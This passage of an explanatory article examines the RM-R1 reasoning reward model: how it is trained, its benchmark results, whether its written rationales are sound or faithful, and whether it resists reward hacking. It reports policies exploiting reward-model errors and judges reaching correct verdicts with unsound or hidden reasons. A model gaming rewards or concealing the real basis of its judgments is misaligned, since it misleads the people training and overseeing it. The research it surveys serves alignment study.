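# What Xiusi Chen's RM-R1 implies for RLHF, reward hacking and preference alignment

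## How RM-R1 judges answers and what its authors claim for it

RM-R1 is a family of reward models, which are language models that judge another language model's answers so that developers can use the judgments as a training signal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the family in *RM-R1*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Most earlier reward models return a number or a short opinion, but RM-R1 writes out its criteria and reasoning before it picks the better of two answers. Xiusi Chen, the first author, was a postdoctoral research fellow at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign when the paper came out and still gave that affiliation at ICLR.

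### Reward models in RLHF

Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to what people want. People read a prompt and two answers and mark the one they prefer, which produces a preference pair. Developers then train a reward model on many thousands of these pairs to predict which answer a person would choose. Finally, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to get higher scores. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that reinforcement learning could work from pairwise human preferences, and Ouyang and colleagues set the pattern for today's assistants with InstructGPT in 2022.

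A reward model is only a substitute for human judges, and it makes errors. In reward hacking, a policy exploits those errors to gain reward instead of giving better answers. For example, it may pad its answers because the reward model scores longer ones higher.

Reward models come in several designs. A scalar reward model reads a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, with no explanation. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

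P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))

A 2-point gap between two answers' scores gives a probability of about 88 percent that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write and gives its judgment as text, often after a few sentences of comment. Chen and colleagues consider scalar models opaque and most generative models' comments too shallow to support a reliable judgment. They propose the reasoning reward model, a generative reward model trained to reason at length before choosing between the two answers.

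### One judgment, step by step

RM-R1 receives a prompt, two answers labeled A and B, and a fixed set of instructions. It first classifies the prompt as "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning covers mathematics, coding and other tasks that need domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers open conversation, simple factual questions, rewriting, safety questions and general requests for help.

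For a chat prompt, the model writes a rubric of weighted criteria for grading answers to that prompt, and justifies the criteria and their weights. In the keynote talk *Data-Centric Knowledge-Enhanced Reasoning and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Chen (2025) used the example of someone who keeps making mistakes at work and asks whether to quit. One answer offers sympathy and suggests talking to a mentor. The other, equally fluent, suggests that the job may not be right for the person. The model wrote a rubric listing empathy, psychological safety, constructive guidance and encouragement of self-efficacy, and chose the supportive answer. An ordinary instruction-following model, judging without a rubric, chose the other one.

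For a reasoning prompt the model writes no rubric. It solves the problem itself, because Chen and colleagues take correctness to be the criterion that matters most there, and then checks both answers against its own solution. (If that solution is wrong, the check has little to stand on.)

Whichever type it has chosen, the model then compares the two answers, quoting or paraphrasing passages from each, and ends with "A" or "B". The rationale is everything it writes to justify that verdict. The model is instructed to weight the criteria, but it doesn't have to score the answers on each one or calculate a weighted total, so the verdict need not follow arithmetically from the rubric.

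### Training

The training data come to about 72,000 preference pairs, roughly two thirds of them on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues first removed about 30 percent of their largest source, a portion in which the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker that opens a chat turn and the accepted answers did not. A judge could have scored well on those pairs by looking for the marker and ignoring the content. The marker's absence is a spurious feature, meaning one that goes with preferred answers without making them better.

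They then trained Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight language model, at sizes of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The first stage is distillation, which means training a model to imitate text written by a stronger one. For about 8,700 of the pairs, commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote rationales that end in the correct verdict, and the Qwen models learned to reproduce them word by word. Distillation alone, in the authors' view, leaves a model too attached to the patterns of its examples. So a second stage applies reinforcement learning to the remaining 64,000 or so pairs, with the reward model now in the position that a policy has in RLHF. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to maximize

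E[ R(x, j) ] − β · KL( r_θ ‖ r_ref )

Here r_θ is the reward model with its current weights. E averages over preference pairs and over the judgments j that the model writes about them. Each pair consists of a prompt x, two answers and a label that names the preferred answer. R(x, j) is the reward for one judgment: +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities over texts have moved from those of r_ref, a frozen copy saved before this stage began. The coefficient β, which RM-R1 sets to 0.001, controls how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

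The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes seven judgments for each pair, and GRPO calculates each judgment's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five of the seven verdicts match the label. The average reward is then 3/7, each correct judgment gets an advantage of about +0.63, and each wrong one gets about −1.58. The update makes the correct judgments more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all seven verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the pair contributes nothing to the reward signal. Every word in a judgment gets the same advantage, so a poor rubric that precedes a correct verdict is reinforced as much as a good one.

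This is an outcome-only reward, which depends on whether the verdict matches the label and not on the rationale. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose it deliberately, and a slide in their ICLR presentation is headed "Single Correctness Reward is Enough". They also tried a reward for correct formatting but found no significant difference, since the distilled models already followed the format.

A second line of RM-R1 models starts from versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had already trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly of long reasoning. These models skip the distillation stage and start with reinforcement learning on the full data. The abridged prompt that Chen and colleagues print for them contains instructions to evaluate impartially and give a verdict in a fixed format, but none of the rubric steps. This matters for interpreting the results because one of these models has the best average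 score.

### Results on the 2025 benchmarks

RM-R1 reports label accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the preference labels, on three public test sets. RewardBench has about 3,000 comparisons across chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small content errors and avoids being swayed by polished style. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 types of real-world situations, and some of its items require the judge to pick the best of several answers.

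| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen-Instruct | reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | generative | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
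| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen-Instruct | reasoning | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 4.9%" matches the relative gap between 81.5 and GPT-4o's 77.7, a difference of 3.8 percentage points.

RM-R1's higher average score comes from RM-Bench, the test with the most mathematics and code. INF-ORM still beats RM-R1 on RewardBench, 95.1 to 91.4, and GPT-4o leads narrowly on RMB. Without RM-Bench, INF-ORM averages slightly more than the better RM-R1 model, 82.8 to 82.2. At 7 billion parameters, RM-R1 scores well below a scalar model of about the same size.

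Chen and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of the recipe with an ablation, a series of runs that add the parts one at a time, using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-Instruct model and RewardBench. Before any of this training, the model scored 85.8. The score rose to 89.5 with reinforcement learning alone, 90.1 with added instructions to write rubrics, 90.8 when prompts were also sorted into chat and reasoning, and 91.4 with distillation beforehand. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. It did fall short of the top score, but it accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Each later step added 0.6 or 0.7 points, which is about the size of the sampling error on a test this small, and adding distillation lowered the score on reasoning prompts from 96.3 to 95.2. A parallel project, *Reward Reasoning Models*, trained its judges by reinforcement learning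 without any written rationales to copy and also reported superior benchmark results, so distillation may help without being necessary.

The most direct test of the value of reasoning compares RM-R1 with the same base model trained to output only the verdict. With the full data, RM-R1 averaged 81.2. Answer-only training reached 77.4, or 77.8 when it followed the distillation stage. Most of the 3.4-point gap between RM-R1 and the better answer-only model comes from RMB (73.0 against 65.4), while on RewardBench the two are nearly level (91.4 against 91.2). But the answer-only models learned by imitation and RM-R1 by reinforcement learning, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone. In a smaller comparison, both models learned by imitation from the same 9,000 or so pairs. The one trained on rationales averaged 79.2 and the one trained only on verdicts 76.6. Some of that 2.6-point difference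 may come from the knowledge of the stronger models that wrote the rationales.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

These comparisons date from 2025, and the baselines have since improved a lot. Researchers still use the same tests. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026), for example, evaluates on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. But the leaders have changed, and on RM-Bench they include scalar models again. In a table in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the strongest version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scores 96.0 on RM-Bench, while the best RM-R1 model, which is four times the size, scores 83.9.

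*Human-AI Curation Synergy* trained the simple Bradley–Terry models in that series on 26 million preference pairs, curated jointly by people and language models, and reported that they outperform generative reward models. RM-R1 was trained on only about 72,000 pairs, so the result leaves open whether reasoning helps when data are equal. It does remove one argument for RM-R1, that a scalar model cannot reach high accuracy on subtle comparisons. The base model also matters a good deal, since a Skywork-V2 model of the same size built on Qwen3 scored only 82.6.

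Newer generative models have also overtaken RM-R1. In October 2026, *RM-OPD* (2026) retested RM-R1's two 7-billion-parameter versions on 16 benchmark subsets, where they averaged 71.2 and 68.3. The paper's own models averaged 75.4 and 76.1, and the higher-scoring one was trained from the same DeepSeek-distilled model as the RM-R1 version that scored 68.3. RM-R1's better 7B version remained marginally ahead only at choosing the best of several answers on RMB.

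RewardBench has become easy for strong models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) introduces a harder successor with newly collected human prompts. An earlier version of the paper, titled *RewardEval*, reported that models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on RewardBench.

### The authors' case

Chen ended the RM-R1 part of the keynote with a slide titled "Core Message" that read "Reward model with thinking improves the rewards accuracy." The paper's argument starts from human judges, who have to work out which standards apply to an answer, weigh them against each other and imagine what would happen if a reader took the advice. Chen and colleagues hold that this takes reasoning, and that a model has no room to reason when it must produce its judgment in one step.

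Chen and colleagues support the argument with two scaling results. The gain from their training grew with model size across the three sizes they tried, and a 14-billion-parameter model became more accurate as they raised its reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens (word fragments). They describe a scaling law for reasoning reward models. Three sizes from one model family are weak evidence for a law, but the main results show the same trend, with the 32B models leading and the 7B models lagging. They acknowledge that long reasoning costs more to run, but expect better engineering to offset much of the expense.

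The paper's second claim is that RM-R1 is interpretable. A developer can read the rubric, see which faults the model found in each answer and judge whether those faults are real. In a case study on the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the paper credits RM-R1 with putting accuracy first and following its own criteria faithfully.

An appendix adds a mathematical reason for the reinforcement-learning stage. Suppose a judge can rely on either a robust feature, which always agrees with the correct label, or a shortcut, which usually does. Let ε be the share of distillation cases where the two disagree, and δ the share in the wider range of cases that reinforcement learning covers. Distillation data are filtered for good examples, so disagreements should be rarer there, making ε smaller than δ. Switching from the shortcut to the robust feature improves the imitation score by only ε but the reward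 by δ. If ε is 1 percent and δ is 10 percent, reinforcement learning gives the judge ten times as strong an incentive to switch.

The proof is valid, but it defines the correct label as whatever the robust feature indicates. Real preference labels may not follow that feature. Where annotators favored longer or tidier answers, rewarding the model for matching their labels reinforces the shortcut of judging by length or tidiness.

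For future work, Chen and colleagues propose having the reward model request a human preference only when its current rubrics do not suffice for a new case. They also want to extend the method to images and other media, and to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools over many steps. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has since used the same two-stage recipe to build a judge that writes a critique and a score for an agent's whole attempt, and then trained agents with it. On the text tasks of GAIA, a test for general assistants, adding the judge's score to the training reward raised accuracy from 34.0 to 36.9 percent. Also letting the agent use the critiques to revise its attempts during training raised accuracy to 43.7 percent. The judge's score supplemented a check of the final answer against the known solution, so training never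 depended on the judge alone.

Chen and colleagues did not train a policy against RM-R1, and every number they report comes from a fixed test set whose answers predate it. Its implications for RLHF are therefore inferred from how often its judgments match the test labels. Malik and colleagues provide some support for this inference. They report that scores on their benchmark correlate highly with a reward model's usefulness in practice, which they checked both in RLHF training and in picking the best of several answers.

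*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives reason for caution. The study trained policies against generative judges, both with 4 billion parameters, and rated the policies on a separate Elo scale like the one used in chess. Training the judge first raised the policy's peak rating. But with judges that reason before answering, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy whose judge was untrained. The researchers also compared checkpoints from a judge's training and found that the most accurate judge on fixed tests does not necessarily produce the best policy.

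## Whether the written reasoning shows why a verdict was reached

Chen and colleagues also claim that RM-R1 is interpretable. Benchmark scores can't test that claim, because they depend only on the verdicts. Testing it requires checking three properties of the rationale. A rationale is consistent if the verdict follows from it, sound if it gives the reasons that make one answer better, and faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. A rationale can easily have some of these properties without the others. If a judge model lists good reasons for preferring answer A and then writes "B", its rationale is sound but inconsistent. A lawyer's closing argument can be consistent and sound but unfaithful, if the lawyer took that side because the client was paying.

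### The sickle-cell case

When Chen and colleagues write that RM-R1 "faithfully follows" its rubrics, they mean that its judgments are consistent with them. Their evidence is a case study with a 14-billion-parameter model. The prompt is "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Answer A is a bare list of 11 items. Answer B explains seven symptoms and advises the reader to consult a healthcare provider. RM-R1 wrote a rubric that gave accuracy 40 percent of the weight, comprehensiveness 30, clarity 20 and helpfulness 10. It rated B better on all four and chose it. A comparison model, trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation, left accuracy out of its rubric and chose A.

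RM-R1's verdict follows from its rationale. But B won on every criterion and would have won under any weights, so this case can't show that the weights matter.

The reasoning is less clearly sound. RM-R1's written reasoning criticizes answer A for listing "vision loss" as a complication, describing it as not typical of sickle cell disease, and describes several of A's items as "inaccurate or uncommon". According to *Complications of SCD*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sickled cells can block blood vessels in the eye, most often in the retina, and the damage can end in permanent blindness. University of Michigan Health's *Sickle Cell Disease* page adds that patients "sometimes" have vision problems, most often those with hemoglobin SC, one type of the disease. It is therefore defensible to call vision loss not typical, but not to call it inaccurate.

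RM-R1 also did not object to answer B's claim that the disease darkens the skin of the hands and feet, which is not usually listed as a symptom. B may well be the better answer, but RM-R1's assessment never mentions what may be the best argument for it. CDC describes sickle cell disease as "associated with severe pain", and answer B describes that pain in some detail, while answer A mentions pain only in connection with skin lesions.

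Written rationales have one advantage here. Anyone can find the vision-loss error in a few minutes by checking a public health page, and nobody could find it from a scalar model's score. But someone still has to check, and Chen and colleagues printed this case as an example of good judging. Checking also shows only whether a stated reason is true, not whether it affected the verdict. RM-R1 might have chosen B even if answer A had left out vision loss.

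### Where the rationales came from

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts of the roughly 8,700 rationales that the Qwen-Instruct versions of RM-R1 learned to imitate. About 25 percent of them, or roughly 2,200, were wrong, mostly on the harder chat prompts. Chen and colleagues gave each of these to OpenAI's o3, together with the prompt and the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a new rationale to fit that verdict.

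Giving a model the answer and asking it to explain can be a reasonable way to get explanations. A teacher with the answer key often explains a problem better than a student without it, and in mathematics a reader can check each step. But on hard chat prompts, the label may record an annotator's taste or a mistake, and o3 had to justify it either way. RM-R1 then learned to write the reasons before the verdict, although o3 had started from the verdict in these examples. Imitation can teach a model what a convincing case for the labeled answer looks like, but not the annotators' own reasons, because o3 was not given them.

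An RM-R1 rubric also largely reflects what two commercial models, Claude and o3, treat as important in an answer, because RM-R1 learned how to weight its criteria from them. A preference label records which answer won but not the criteria, so it gives no basis for weighting accuracy at 40 percent rather than 25. Chen and colleagues observed that Claude kept safety in view, while o3 tended to overemphasize helpfulness at safety's expense. Even the labels are only partly human. HelpSteer2, a collection of human ratings, supplies about 7,200 of the 72,000 or so training pairs, while the code pairs come from programs with deliberately planted bugs.

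The reinforcement-learning stage rewards only the outcome, so it gives no direct incentive to correct any of this. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that two judges that are right equally often can earn the same reward while writing very different rationales.

### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often this happens, including in RM-R1. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales they used for comparison. For HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons with written human reviews, Gemini merged the reviews of each pair into one rationale. For the tests RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, it had only the label and wrote a justification to match, much as o3 had done for RM-R1.

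Gemini 3 Pro also did the grading. It picked out the decisive factors in the reference and checked whether the judge's rationale explicitly named them, then returned a pass or a fail. In the paper's example, someone has frozen during a presentation, and a judge prefers the more comforting of two replies because it uses bullet points. The verdict is right and the rationale fails. The main measure is

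spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a failed rationale / all correct verdicts

Multiplying label accuracy by one minus this rate gives the share of all cases in which both verdict and rationale are right. On HelpSteer3 the results, in percent, were:

| Judge | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Verdict and rationale both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |
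| GPT-5, thinking version | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen-Instruct | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 73.2 | 50.7 | 36.1 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, no judge training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only training | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align training | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |

Half of the DeepSeek-based RM-R1 model's correct verdicts came with rationales that failed, as did a third of the Qwen-Instruct model's. Gemini's failure rate was 5.6 percent, but this is a poor comparison because Gemini also wrote the references and graded the rationales. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison, and its failure rate is still far below RM-R1's.

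The DeepSeek-based model has the best average on the 2025 benchmarks but the worse rationales of the two models. Unlike the other model, it was not trained to imitate Claude and o3. That training stage may have taught sounder reasons, or it may have taught a style of explanation that another strong commercial model rates highly. These figures can't distinguish between those possibilities.

Lai and colleagues tested outcome-only training on RM-R1's data sources plus HelpSteer3. The training raised Qwen3-14B's label accuracy by 1.4 points, but it also raised its spurious correctness from 40.0 to 46.9 percent, and by about nine points on each of the other two tests. The 8-billion-parameter model changed much less, with its rate falling from 45.8 to 44.6 percent on HelpSteer3 and rising by one to two points elsewhere. Outcome-only training doesn't repair rationales, but how much it damages them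 seems to depend on the model.

R-Align, the remedy the paper is named after, rewards the judge only when its verdict is right and a second model accepts its rationale. The second model was the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, because Gemini cost too much to run throughout training. R-Align cut the 14B model's rate to 29.2 percent.

### What unsound reasons do to a policy

Unsound rationales would matter less if the verdicts still trained good policies. Lai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B against two judges. One was Qwen3-14B, with no judge training, and the other was RRM-32B, from the *Reward Reasoning Models* project. The judges' label accuracies differ by less than a point on all three tests. Each judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model and returned +1 or −1. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but results diverged on outside tests of science, code,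 instruction following and conversation. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the scores of the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

RRM-32B had the higher rate of spurious correctness, 59.0 percent against 40.0, but the two judges differ in many other ways. A cleaner comparison starts from the same model and changes only the judge's reward. The policy averaged 53.9 across eight tests before it was trained with a judge. With a 14B judge, it reached 59.4 when the judge had outcome-only training and 61.7 when the judge was trained with R-Align. With an 8B judge, the scores were 57.6 and 59.7. An 8B judge with no judge training produced 58.1, so outcome-only training made the 8B judge slightly worse for training the policy.

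Across the reward models, the policy's average score correlated at 0.947 with the share of HelpSteer3 cases in which verdict and rationale were both right, and at 0.366 with label accuracy. But there were apparently only seven reward models, six of them versions of the same two Qwen3 models and none of them RM-R1. Label accuracy also varied only between about 73 and 76 percent, a narrow range in which to detect a correlation. If the seven points were independent, a conventional 95 percent interval would run from roughly −0.5 to 0.9 around 0.366, and would stay above 0.6 around 0.947. The study is therefore decent evidence that sound rationales go with better policies, but weak evidence that label accuracy doesn't.

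### Matching human reasons

The Qwen team at Alibaba, which makes RM-R1's base models, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, took the human reviews in HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split each into separate, concrete reasons, keeping cases with three to seven. The judge under test lists five reasons of its own. Another model pairs the two lists, using each reason at most once, and scores each match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency (a measure of soundness here, despite its name) is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers:

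RC = (1/N) Σ S_k / H_k

S_k is the best total matching score for case k, H_k is the number of human reasons, and N is the number of cases.

One case asks for ads for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the answer the human reviewer preferred. o3's reasoning included the facts that the other answer broke the limit and never named the app, and it matched three of the reviewer's four reasons. o3-mini's reasoning matched none of them. It praised the emojis and credited the winning answer for stating that its ads were under 100 characters, without checking whether they were.

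The best of 19 frontier models scored only about 0.4. A judge that gives five reasons can't match all of a list of seven, so it can't get a perfect score. If two careful people would also overlap only in part, the realistic maximum is lower still.

Outcome-only training reduced rationale consistency from 25 to 21 percent. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe a judge that is right for the wrong reasons, though in AI safety the term usually means a model hiding its aims from its trainers.

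Their remedy multiplies the outcome reward by a score for the rationale, so a judge gets no reward for a correct verdict if none of its reasons match. Rationale consistency rose from 25 to 37 percent, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. A policy trained against this judge scored 69.1 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, compared with 62.0 percent for a policy whose judge was trained only on outcomes. But on a separate set of creative-writing judgments with different annotators, rationale consistency rose only from 23.9 to 25.3 percent.

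Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the rationale, and the judge then produced verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. So writing reasons before the verdict doesn't guarantee even that the two agree, and the outcome reward helps keep them consistent.

### Does a sound rationale have to match a reference?

Two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, so a grader that compares rationales with a single reference may unfairly fail one of them. Lai and colleagues accept this in principle but think it matters little in practice, because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail their test. The researchers take this as a sign that good preference data have a fairly objective logic that capable judges find.

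Strong models may share habits, so agreement among them is not quite the same as objectivity. GPT-5's thinking version passed Gemini's grading on 88 percent of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, yet no model in the Qwen team's study recovered much more than 40 percent of the reasons that human reviewers gave on the same dataset. The first measure covers the decisive factors and the second covers every reason, but the gap is wide enough to make the reply less reassuring. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's grading against people on 53 cases and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). But those people judged whether a rationale matched Gemini's reference, not whether the reference gave the only good reason.

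Sun and colleagues dispense with reference rationales. Their method, DeCert, splits a rationale into individual claims and checks whether the evidence supports each one, treating a conclusion as no stronger than its weakest premise. A language model separately lists the important differences between the two answers, without seeing the rationale, and DeCert measures how many of them the rationale covers. Finally it tests whether the verified claims are enough to settle the verdict. For each criterion k with weight w_k, let L_k be the smallest lead that the claims guarantee the chosen answer, from −1 (far behind) to +1 (far ahead). The guaranteed margin is

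Σ w_k L_k

and the verdict follows only if this is positive. The sickle-cell rubric makes a convenient illustration. Suppose answer B has a secure lead of 0.5 on comprehensiveness, clarity and helpfulness, which together carry 60 percent of the weight. If the accuracy claims fail and leave that criterion open, the margin is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, and the rationale no longer supports the verdict. If B is at least level on accuracy, the margin is 0.3 and the verdict stands.

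An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained on these scores reached 76.2 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5 percent for one trained on the same data with verdicts alone. The method removes the need for a reference, but a model still decides which differences are important.

### Tests of faithfulness

All of these methods grade the text of a rationale, but a judge could write an excellent argument for a verdict it would have reached anyway. Detecting this requires an experiment that changes something and checks whether the verdict changes too. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, does this by inserting altered reasoning into a model's output. It counts a model as faithful only if its text is coherent and the reasoning changes what follows.

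Outcome-only rewards don't reliably produce reasoning that shows why a verdict was reached. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that such training can raise accuracy without making the written reasoning matter more to the answer. Imitating a small set of expert reasoning chains helped, as did adding a reward for reasoning that influences the answer. RM-R1's distillation stage resembles the first method, which is a point in its favor, although o3 wrote about a quarter of that stage's chains after being given the answer.

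Experiments on language-model judges give more specific grounds for doubt. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of answers and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 percentage points toward whichever answer was dated 2025 instead of 1950, and its stated reasons never mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on creative writing, also without mentioning the date. Qwen3-235B cited the date in 57 percent of its reasons on factual questions and still shifted by 32 points. The experiment shows how easily a plausible rationale can omit the real cause of a verdict. However, these judges gave their verdict before their reason, so the reason could not have influenced it. RM-R1 writes its reasoning first, which makes such influence possible.

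*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to RM-R1 because its judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for RM-R1's smallest Instruct version. The judge decided whether medical answers met a given criterion. The researchers ran two tests in which a perfectly responsive judge would change its verdict every time. When they reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict flipped in only 16.8 percent of cases for answers from one model and 32.2 percent for answers from another. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it, the verdict differed in 37.7 percent of pairs.

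The test itself may have caused some of those failures. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and an answer that gives no dose can fail both "states the correct dose" and "states a wrong dose". The judge also lacked RM-R1's training, which may have made RM-R1 more responsive to its rubric. Still, RM-R1's 7B model was trained from a model that often ignored what its rubric said.

Neither team tested RM-R1, but its weights are public and the experiment would be simple. A researcher could stop RM-R1 after it writes its rubric, change the weight on accuracy from 40 percent to 5, and let it continue. In the sickle-cell case, the researcher could replace the complaint about vision loss with a statement that the symptom is real. If edits like these never changed the verdict, across many cases where they should, the written rationale would have no effect on it. Such tests would matter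 more if base models became better at reasoning without writing it down, because a rationale could then leave out more of what produced the verdict.

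## Whether reasoning makes a reward model harder to game

Written reasoning might make reward hacking harder, because a judge that lists an answer's errors before choosing may detect that a polished answer is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving a judge answers that look good but are worse than the alternatives. They can also train a policy against the judge and check whether a second judge also rates the answers as improving. RM-R1 does well when the misleading answers are fixed in advance, but it is much less clear how well it would do when a policy is trained against it.

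### Style against substance

RM-Bench has three versions of each better and worse answer: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. On easy items the better answer has the more elaborate style, on normal items the styles match, and on hard items the worse answer has the more elaborate style. A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100 percent on easy items and zero on hard ones, while guessing would score 50 percent on both.

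| Model | Easy | Hard | Math | Code | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 89.5 | 76.7 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 74.2 |
| RM-R1 14B, from Qwen-Instruct | 82.6 | 68.8 | 75.4 | 60.6 | 93.6 | 75.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 91.8 | 44.8 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 94.8 | 66.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (scalar) | 85.4 | 45.1 | 71.4 | 49.7 | 85.5 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B (scalar) | 84.6 | 50.2 | 61.9 | 53.2 | 89.6 | 71.3 |
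| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (no written reasoning) | 57.5 | 69.4 | 52.3 | 49.6 | 78.9 | 78.6 |

INF-ORM's score falls from 91.8 on easy items to 44.8 on hard ones, which is worse than guessing, while the strongest RM-R1 model's score falls only from 89.5 to 76.7. This difference is the best evidence in Chen and colleagues' paper that reasoning makes a reward model harder to game.

But the advantage varies widely across domains. In math, RM-R1 scores 91.8, against 71.4 for the best scalar model. Math and code together account for about 84 percent of its overall lead over INF-ORM. In safety, the two are nearly level. In chat, the best RM-R1 model scores 75.6 and the best scalar model 71.3, but with only 129 chat prompts, that difference could easily be chance. SOLAR, which judges without written reasoning, beats every RM-R1 model in chat.

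This pattern makes sense, because RM-R1 can judge answers to a math problem against its own solution as well as by their style, while for a chat prompt it has only its rubric. But preference models matter most for chat, since developers can often check math and code without one. Chen and colleagues report results by difficulty and by domain separately, so we can't tell how well RM-R1 does on hard chat items.

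RM-R1 does better on open-ended requests in a later comparison. *Open Rubric System* (2026) tested reward models on 1,000 real user queries each for question answering and writing. The 32B Qwen-Instruct version of RM-R1 scored 73.1 percent on question answering and 84.3 percent on writing, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 64.0 and 76.3 percent. However, the test used ordinary pairs of answers that nobody had designed to sway a judge with style.

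Reasoning also doesn't account for all of RM-R1's resistance to style. RM-R1's training data include about 8,500 pairs from OffsetBias, a collection meant to counter biases such as a preference for longer answers. When Chen and colleagues trained the 32B Qwen-Instruct model on the full data to output only a verdict, it scored 75.4 on RM-Bench. INF-ORM scored 70.9 and the matching RM-R1 model scored 79.1, so more than half of RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM appeared without any written reasoning.

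Training data can greatly change a scalar model's score on hard items. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, trained a plain scalar model with 3 billion parameters on answer pairs labeled by GPT-4o. It scored 91.9 on easy items and 13.6 on hard ones. The same model scored 43.2 on hard items when trained on an existing preference dataset. Newer scalar models score much higher. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model that averages 96.0 on RM-Bench must score at least 88 on hard items, because the average weights the three difficulty levels equally.

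Even so, RM-Bench covers only a few kinds of stylistic change. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) altered the benchmark's prompts and answers in ten ways, such as adding typos, swapping in synonyms or translating the answers, and measured how much this lowered 26 reward models' confidence in the better answer. The models were generally robust in math and code, but they were brittle in chat and safety. In chat, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model's confidence fell significantly when the answers contained synonyms or were translated. Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the models. The more fragile the reward model, the more training on similarly altered material hurt its policy (a rank correlation of −0.88). They did not test RM-R1, so it is unknown whether its reasoning would help with such changes.

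### Whether reinforcement learning removes shortcuts

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect RM-R1 to resist spurious features. They argue in an appendix that reinforcement learning gives a judge more incentive to drop such a feature than imitation does. They attribute this to how often the feature conflicts with the correct verdict, which is at a low rate ε in the distillation data and a higher rate δ in the cases that reinforcement learning covers.

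The appendix adds that a small dataset may contain no disagreements at all. The probability of this in N independent examples is

(1 − ε)^N

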